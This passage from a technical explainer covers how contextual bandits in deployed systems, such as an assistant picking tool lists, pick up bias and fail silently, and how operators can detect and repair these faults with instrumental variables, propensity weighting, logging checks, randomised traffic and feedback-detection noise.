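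A learner that settles on an estimate of 10 loses almost nothing, because it recommends sports to readers above 0.1 when the right cutoff is 0.067. One that settles on 2 recommends sports only to readers above 0.5 and loses about 19% of the reward it could have earned, yet its data keep confirming the estimate. Li and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why similar firms persist with different practices.

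They also prove that the equation can have any number of solutions, but the proof chooses ε to produce them. It shows what is possible, not how often it happens. If the expected value of ε rises or falls in a straight line with v, the cutoff has no effect on the slope, and the learner has only the ordinary bias of a regression with a missing variable. (Li, Luo and Zhang, in *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, an earlier version of the paper, used the term only for the bias beyond this ordinary one.)

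### Correcting the bias with instruments

Random exploration doesn't fix the regression. In the example, a learner that recommended sports to readers at random would still estimate a slope of 17, not 15. Li and colleagues instead use instrumental variables, which shift the context but have no other connection to the reward. Suppose the recorded context is how long a visitor has been browsing, which also depends on free time. A randomly assigned page layout that keeps some visitors browsing longer could be an instrument, provided it affects reading only through browsing time.

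The standard method, two-stage least squares, first uses the instruments to predict the context and then relates the reward to the predictions. This leaves out the variation that comes from free time. The algorithm, IV-Greedy, applies it in three phases:

1. It chooses arms at random for a number of rounds proportional to ln T, and runs a separate two-stage regression for each arm.
2. For another period proportional to ln T, it chooses the arm that looks best under these estimates without updating them.
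3. It continues to choose the arm that looks best, but now updates the estimates after every round with one joint regression over all arms, using the data since the start of phase 2.

The regression has to be joint because the learner's choice of arm depends on the context, which is related to the hidden factor. Among the rounds with one arm, even a good instrument may be related to free time. The second phase guards against an unlucky start. If its length doesn't grow with T, then with positive probability the estimates for an arm never converge and regret grows in proportion to T.

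With valid instruments, regret grows only as ln T, which is the best possible rate for this kind of problem, and the estimates approach a normal distribution, so ordinary confidence intervals work. Li and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated runs of 20,000 rounds with two arms and six unknown coefficients. The middle columns are for a coefficient with a true value of 4:

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation | True values inside 95% intervals |
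|---|---|---|---|
| IV-Greedy | −0.01 | 0.68 | 94.6% to 95.7% |
| Greedy, with a separate instrumental regression for each arm | −0.58 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| UCB with ordinary regression | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0% |
| Random choice for 50 rounds, then no more updates | −0.19 | 2.08 | 90.8% to 94.7% |

The two methods with the most consistent estimates were consistently wrong.

Valid instruments are hard to find. The theorem requires at least as many as there are arms times context variables, so three tool lists and ten variables would need at least 30. In the simulation, Li and colleagues made nine instruments from two variables and a constant, using thresholds and products. This requires the stronger assumption that ε averages zero at every value of those variables. Researchers can't fully confirm from the data that an instrument has no other connection to the reward. The page layout in the example might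 also annoy people, which would affect reading directly. *Causal Bandits* (2022) combines instruments with an optimistic bandit that sometimes chooses at random, but it also assumes that suitable instruments are available.

An operator who only wants to know which policy is better may not need instruments. In the news example, the hidden factor, free time, adds the same amount to the reward of either article, and the learner chooses by recorded age alone. If the site sometimes chose at random and logged the propensities, comparing the two articles among readers of the same age would cancel out the effect of free time. Instruments are more useful when the learner relies on a regression formula or when someone wants to know α itself.

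### Could weighting replace the update guard?

Weighting can't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing, because it only corrects for which arm the policy sampled. In the earlier example, conversation diluted success rates of 70% and 50% to 28% and 20%. Weighting with perfect propensities would still give 28% and 20%, because those are the correct averages of the recorded rewards.

Weighting restores the right order if chance or the policy's use of context gave the lists different shares of conversation, but not if the lists themselves cause the difference. For the two lists whose users write "thanks" after every success, the self-normalised estimates are still 0.41 and 0.33 because every message in a conversation has the same weight.

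Weighting can also magnify a false failure. If the bandit shows a list with probability 0.02 and the user writes "thanks", the resulting 0 is uninformative but gets a weight of 50. The guard removes that 0 before it enters the estimate.

The guard, which skips conversational turns before the bandit chooses, does not correct for an uneven mix of real tasks. In the two-type log, every visit was a task, and A still looked more than twice as good as B. An operator should therefore use the guard and also weight the task turns that remain.

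### Rewards that are missing

Sometimes a task has a real outcome that the log doesn't contain, for example because the user never rated the answer. If the chance of getting a rating depends only on recorded variables, the operator can include it in the weight:

1 / (propensity × probability of observing the reward).

Suppose the assistant shows list B for a random 20% of 5,000 messages, half of them about travel and half about arithmetic. Users rate half of the travel answers but only a tenth of the arithmetic ones:

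| | Showings of B | Ratings | Rated successes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 500 | 250 | 100 | 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 |
| Arithmetic | 500 | 50 | 40 | 1/(0.2 × 0.1) = 50 |

The average rating is 140/300, or 0.47. The weighted estimate is (100 × 10 + 40 × 50)/5,000 = 0.60, which is right, since B succeeds on 40% of travel requests and 80% of arithmetic ones.

Off-policy correction fails if the chance of a rating depends on the unseen result. Suppose a list succeeds on 600 of 1,000 tasks, and users rate half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. The operator gets 200 bad ratings and 60 good ones, a success rate of 23%. Weighting every rating by the overall response rate of 26% still gives 23%. The same 260 ratings would be just as likely if the list succeeded 23% of the time and users rated successes and failures equally often, so collecting more ratings can't distinguish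 the two cases.

*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) proves that the usual value estimator in its setting becomes biased when the reward affects its own chance of being recorded, and proposes weights that account for this effect. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, use a later event as a clue to the missing reward. In medicine, this could be the patient's later condition. For an assistant, it could be whether the user soon repeats the request. The later event must be related to the missing reward but, given the reward and the recorded history, unrelated to whether the reward was recorded. The second condition could fail if users who leave ratings also come back more often. Contacting a random sample of the users who left no rating is a more direct remedy, if enough of them answer.

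A guard applied after the reply creates the same problem. In the earlier example, the guard dropped 85 of the poor list's 100 tasks and kept 10 successes and 5 failures, a success rate of 67%. Weighting the 15 remaining rows by their 15% chance of passing the guard still gives (10/0.15)/100, or 67%. Text-only failures have no chance of passing, so no row in the log can represent the ones the guard dropped.

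## How can an operator tell that the loop has gone wrong?

Most of the failures described so far produce no error message. The greedy learner that drops a better tool list still completes half its tasks, and that steady rate looks like normal operation. Its counts of choices and updates also keep rising, but they show only that the code ran.

The recorded success rate can mislead in either direction. The guard that judged turns after the reply recorded a 67% success rate for a list that completed 10% of its tasks. A fall in the rate may mean only that users have started making harder requests. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in a deployed system of language-model agents, where no detector raised an alert and the faults were discovered hours to months later.

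To find such a fault, an operator needs evidence from outside the part that may be broken. A complete log can supply some of it, but the rest has to come from tests with a known answer and from traffic that the learner doesn't control.

### What to log on every turn

The log needs an entry for every turn, including those the update guard skips. Each entry should contain:

- an identifier, so that a late reward reaches the right choice
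- the context, copied at the moment of choice, because a user profile may change before the learner trains on it
- the options available, so that an analyst can tell a list the policy passed over from one it couldn't use
- the choice, meaning both the list the policy drew and the list the model received
- the propensity of the list the model received, with the policy's version and the random seed
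- the guard's decision on whether the turn may update the estimates, and the reason
- the reward, its time of arrival and its source, such as a user's rating, an automatic check or a default value.

Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, measured what happens when parts of such a log are wrong. They took a day of data from the MSN news site, put a fault into a random 80% of it and trained a policy on that part. They then compared the policy's estimated performance on the faulty data and on the clean remainder. With correct data, the two estimates agreed to within 5%.

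| Fault in the training data | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrive before the others | 1.3 |
| An override changes 10% of choices, but the propensities stay the same | 3.0 |
| The chosen article is marked as such in the context | 8.7 |
| 20% of browsing histories have default values | 1.2 |
| Users' demographic details are missing | 2.4 |

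The largest error comes from one extra column in the training data. The policy learns to rely on this column, but its values don't exist until after the choice, so the policy's performance on the training data doesn't show how well it will perform in use.

Agarwal and colleagues record a default reward, such as 0, if none arrives within a fixed time. This is reasonable when a missing reward means that the user didn't click. But if the connection that delivers clicks breaks, the same default records every click as a failure. An operator who logs whether each reward was observed or filled in by default can see the share of defaults rise.

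An operator can also test the recorded propensities without using any rewards. In an earlier example, the log gave list C a propensity of 0.10, but a later check replaced the list half the time. Over 10,000 messages, C should appear about 1,000 times, give or take 30, and it appears 500 times. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, call this comparison the arithmetic mean test. Their harmonic mean test adds 1/p for each message with C and 1/(1 − p) for each message without it. The average should be 2, and here it is

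(500/0.10 + 9,500/0.90) / 10,000 = 1.56.

Both tests require a fixed set of options. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) proposes one that also works when the options vary, which is to check that the average importance weight is 1 for any new policy. For "always use C", it is 0.5. (An average below 1 can also mean that the new policy uses arms the old one never tried.)

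These tests miss errors that cancel out. If C's true propensity is 0.15 for travel messages and 0.05 for equally common arithmetic messages, a log that records 0.10 for both will pass all three tests. Running the tests separately for each kind of message would expose the error. Replaying the random draws is stricter, because the logged seed and probabilities should reproduce every choice. Agarwal and colleagues diagnosed several failures just by finding where a replay first differed from the live run, which in some cases revealed lost data.

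### A learner that recorded 5,657 plays and learned nothing

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, describe a fault of this kind in their own product, a memory system for AI agents. The system searches stored memories in several ways, such as by meaning, exact words and date. A Thompson sampling bandit chooses how much weight each kind of search gets, and each arm is one set of weights. The reward is meant to reflect whether the agent used what the search found.

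In August 2026 the developers examined three of their own databases and found that, for every arm,

α − α₀ = β − β₀ = n/2,

where α₀ and β₀ are the starting values and n is the number of times the bandit had played the arm. This was true of 459 of 459 arms after 5,657 plays. The figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't check them because the databases are private.

The equation means that each arm's rewards averaged exactly 0.5. This would happen if every reward was 0.5, or if each arm had equal numbers of successes and failures. But an arm with a true success rate of 50% has only an 8% chance of exactly 50 successes in 100 trials, and ten such arms would all do so about once in 100 billion attempts. A second learner in the same system, which estimates how far to trust each source of information, had kept its individual rewards, and all 629 were 0.5.

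Thompson sampling can choose unevenly among arms with the same estimated mean reward. Neutral rewards narrow an arm's posterior without moving its mean, so arms with more plays have narrower posteriors. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with arms at Beta(1, 1), Beta(10, 10) and Beta(100, 100), which all have a mean of 0.5, and it chose them 45%, 29% and 26% of the time. The split depended on how often each arm had been played before, which isn't a measure of its quality.

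When the developers traced the path from the agent's behaviour to the reward, they found mismatched identifiers. One component labelled each search with a session identifier, and another used these labels to match searches with what the agent did next. Searches from one kind of agent software got placeholder labels, which the matching component ignored because they didn't stand for real conversations. Each rule made sense alone, but together they kept every sign of engagement from reaching the bandit, and the system recorded the missing signal as a neutral 0.5. After 200 of these neutral rewards, a real success moves an arm's mean by 0.0025, instead of the 0.167 it would have moved without them.

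The identifier fault may not explain the missing rewards on all 459 arms. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute them to a change on 27 July, which stopped the system from recording which plays were waiting for an outcome. But the last recorded plays are from that day, so the change can't easily explain why earlier plays had no reward. The identifier fault might explain that, although the developers measured it later and on different data. They say they can't determine which fault caused which part of the problem.

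The repaired versions label searches with the real conversation where there is one. If no feedback arrives, they close the play as "unobserved" and leave the posterior alone. To test the repair, the developers ran 120 searches under each of three conditions, with simulated agent behaviour and otherwise identical software:

| Condition | Searches waiting for an outcome | Rewards assigned | Arms whose mean moved |
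|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder identifiers | 0 | 0 | None |
| Conversation identifiers | 120 | 120 | 82 of 82 |
| Conversation identifiers, agent ignores the results | 120 | 0 | None |

With the repair, every arm the bandit had tried moved, one of them by 0.343. The third condition matters because a system that gave rewards just for searching would also have moved the arms. The experiment shows that a signal can now reach the arms.

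Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that their result does not come from deployment. In their live database, the repaired system had recorded 60 plays. It had closed 40 as unobserved, 8 were still open, and the other 12 had received rewards of exactly 0.5. All 165 arms were still at their starting mean. The developers later found a second fault in the formula that scores outcomes, which starts at 0.5 and adds bonuses or subtracts penalties. An outcome with no signal therefore scored 0.5, and all 492 outcomes on record had that score.

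### Testing whether the posteriors have moved

The test that exposed the stalled bandit compares each arm's posterior mean with its prior mean. If no arm's mean has moved after a minimum number of observations, the test flags the learner as stalled. The test doesn't apply before that minimum, since a new learner should still be at its prior.

Bhardwaj and colleagues list several cases that the test gets wrong. The test raises a false alarm if successes and failures happen to balance exactly on every arm. The whole learner passes if a single arm is moving, even if 164 others have stalled, so it's better to check each arm separately. The test can also miss a stalled arm if the software caps α and β, because the cap can shift the mean.

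Comparing means also works only for priors centred on 0.5. The tool bandit that starts at Beta(3, 1) has a prior mean of 0.75. Ten neutral rewards would move an arm to Beta(8, 6), with a mean of 0.57, so the arm would seem to be learning. With a prior like this, the operator should check whether α and β have risen by equal amounts.

A bandit's posteriors can move a great deal even when it is learning the wrong thing, for example if it records a failure for every "thanks". An operator can check for this in a copy of the system by running a task known to succeed, a task known to fail, and a greeting, each with a different new arm. If the arms start at Beta(1, 1), they should end at Beta(2, 1), Beta(1, 2) and Beta(1, 1) respectively, and no other arm should change.

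### Evidence that disappears

That last condition would also have caught the decay bug in *The bandit that forgot every reward*, where every update shrank the evidence for all arms by 1%. If the bandit updates an arm in every round, the arm retains at most

1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 observations.

If the bandit chooses it only once in 20 updates, its evidence shrinks by a factor of 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 between choices, and it retains

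1 / (1 − 0.82) = 5.5 observations.

More running time doesn't help, because the old evidence disappears as fast as new evidence arrives.

The arm with 261 selections in that blog post received them over 4,290 updates. If they had been evenly spaced, the arm would have had about 6.6 observations beyond its prior, but it had only 0.4. Another arm, with 265 selections, had 18. Timing probably explains the difference, because the bug erased the evidence from old selections and left recent evidence nearly intact. The number of selections is therefore almost no guide to how much evidence supports an arm's estimate. The operator should calculate from the log how much evidence each arm should have and compare this with the rise in α + β.

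The project corrected the rule and added a test that updating one arm leaves the others unchanged. It didn't rebuild the old posteriors, because a replay would have to reproduce the order of choices and the arms available at each point, and small errors there could bias the result.

Shrinking unused arms can be reasonable. A tool list can improve while the bandit isn't using it, so an operator may want old evidence to expire. In that case, the evidence should decay with elapsed time, at a rate chosen for that purpose. In the blog's system, the rate at which an arm lost its evidence depended on how often the bandit used the other arms.

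### A randomised slice of traffic

To check whether the bandit has settled on the worse list, the operator can set aside a small share of tasks and assign lists to them at random with fixed probabilities. Tests on the posteriors can't show this. The averages from the set-aside tasks are free of the bias from adaptive sampling, provided the operator fixes the number of trials in advance.

The cost depends on the size of the difference the operator wants to detect. For a difference δ between two success rates near p, each list needs about

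n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / δ²

trials. The two constants are for a test with a 5% false-positive rate that detects a real difference 80% of the time. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1,600. Two lists need 3,200 trials, and if the slice is 2% of traffic, the assistant has to handle 160,000 turns to provide them. These have to be real tasks, so if 60% of turns are conversation, the total rises to 400,000.

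Few users get a worse result because of this. The worse list gets 1,600 of the trials, which leads to 80 fewer successes than the better list would produce. If the bandit is stuck on the worse list, it loses about 7,800 successes on the other 98% of the traffic over the same period.

The wait is often the bigger problem. An assistant with 1,000 tasks a day would need 160 days to collect enough trials from a 2% slice, or 16 days from a 20% slice. Detecting a difference of 0.20 takes only about 100 trials per list. Large services can collect trials faster. Li and colleagues randomised spelling corrections for a small fraction of a search engine's users and collected about 15 million page views in a week. MSN, which handled thousands of requests a second, randomised a third of its choices.

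The results of a long test may also be out of date before it ends. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and then stopped updating it. It got 73% as many clicks as a freshly trained policy on the second day and 46% as many on the third. News changes faster than most people's tasks, but an operator still shouldn't treat a six-month-old result as current.

If the bandit chooses at random and logs its propensities, the operator can also use its ordinary traffic to estimate how a fixed baseline would have done. Microsoft's system did this continuously in a replay of MSN data. The learned policy overtook the editors' ranking after about 65,000 interactions and was 42% ahead by the end of the day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest an alert or an automatic return to the baseline when the learned policy falls behind, though at the time none of their deployments had either in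 production. The operator can check these estimates against the slice. If the weighted estimate for a list differs from its average in the slice by more than chance would explain, either the propensities are wrong or the operator is applying them incorrectly.

Randomising each message separately doesn't work when earlier recommendations shape later behaviour, because the same user then gets both treatments. In that case the operator should randomise users instead, and keep each user in the same group long enough for habits to form.

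### Adding noise to detect feedback

Sometimes the operator doesn't know how the system might be influencing its own inputs and can't switch it off to find out. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes adding a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The paper defines feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any predictions.

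Suppose a music site scores each listener's interest in jazz and plays more jazz to people with high scores. The site adds random noise to the scores and calculates new ones a week later. Because the noise didn't depend on anything about the listeners, if people whose scores were raised now tend to score higher than people whose scores were lowered, the site's own recommendations must have caused the difference.

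In the simplest case, a rise of 1 in the published score raises the next score by β (a slope here, unrelated to the Beta distribution). The analyst estimates it as

β̂ = Cov(next score, noise) / Var(noise).

Much of the variation in the next score is unrelated to feedback, so the analyst first subtracts the part that the current score predicts. If s is the standard deviation of the remainder, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of listeners, the standard error of β̂ is about s/(σ√n). With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 listeners, the standard error is 0.016, so a slope of 0.05 would be about three standard errors from zero. Halving σ would require four times as many listeners for the same precision.

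Real feedback may be stronger at some scores than at others, or jump at a threshold where the system starts to promote an item. Wager and colleagues therefore also fit a curve f that gives the feedback at each score. This version assumes that feedback adds f to what the next score would have been without feedback.

A pilot tested the method on a search engine's classifier, which engineers were about to connect to other predictive systems. The pilot used historical data with artificial feedback, so it did not detect a loop in the live system. The feedback came from half a dozen rules that raised certain inputs in the next period if the current prediction was positive. The pilot used about 100,000 data points, half of them to fit the classifier, and simulated five periods with a noise level of 0.1. The method recovered the shape of the feedback, though not perfectly, even though the rules violated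 its additive assumption. Six further simulations also went well, including one with no feedback.

The linear analysis assumes a fixed model, but a bandit changes after every result, so noise would affect its later estimates through ordinary learning. The operator can avoid this by calculating both scores with a frozen copy of the model. Even then, the operator can't tell from this method whether the recommendations changed people's tastes or only their click histories, or whether the effect is harmful.

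### Matching symptoms to repairs

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the operator should run the test before making the repair.

| Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An arm has had no trials for a long time | Give it a fixed number of random trials | Use a rule that keeps exploring, such as UCB1 or Thompson sampling |
| Plays increase but posterior means stay at the prior | Posterior-movement test; count the distinct reward values and their sources | Reconnect the reward; leave the posterior unchanged when there is no signal |
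| An arm has many selections but a very wide posterior | Compare the rise in α + β with the evidence in the log | Shrink only the updated arm, or forget by elapsed time |
| An arm's recorded average differs from its average in the slice | Check whether the mix of tasks differs too | Weight by propensity; report the slice average |
| Differences between arms shrink when people chat more | Recalculate the averages on tasks alone | Skip conversational turns before the bandit chooses |
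| One list has far more skipped turns than another | Read a random sample of the skipped turns | Move the guard's decision before the choice |
| Arms appear more or less often than their propensities imply | Arithmetic and harmonic mean tests; replay with the logged seed | Log the propensity of the final choice, after any override |
| Arms with fast rewards look best | Compare reward delays between arms | Wait the same time for every arm |
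| Users increasingly choose what the system shows them | Noise test, or a long comparison of randomly assigned users | Vary exposure and add new items |
| The learned policy does no better than a fixed one | Compare both on randomised traffic | Return to the fixed policy while looking for the cause |
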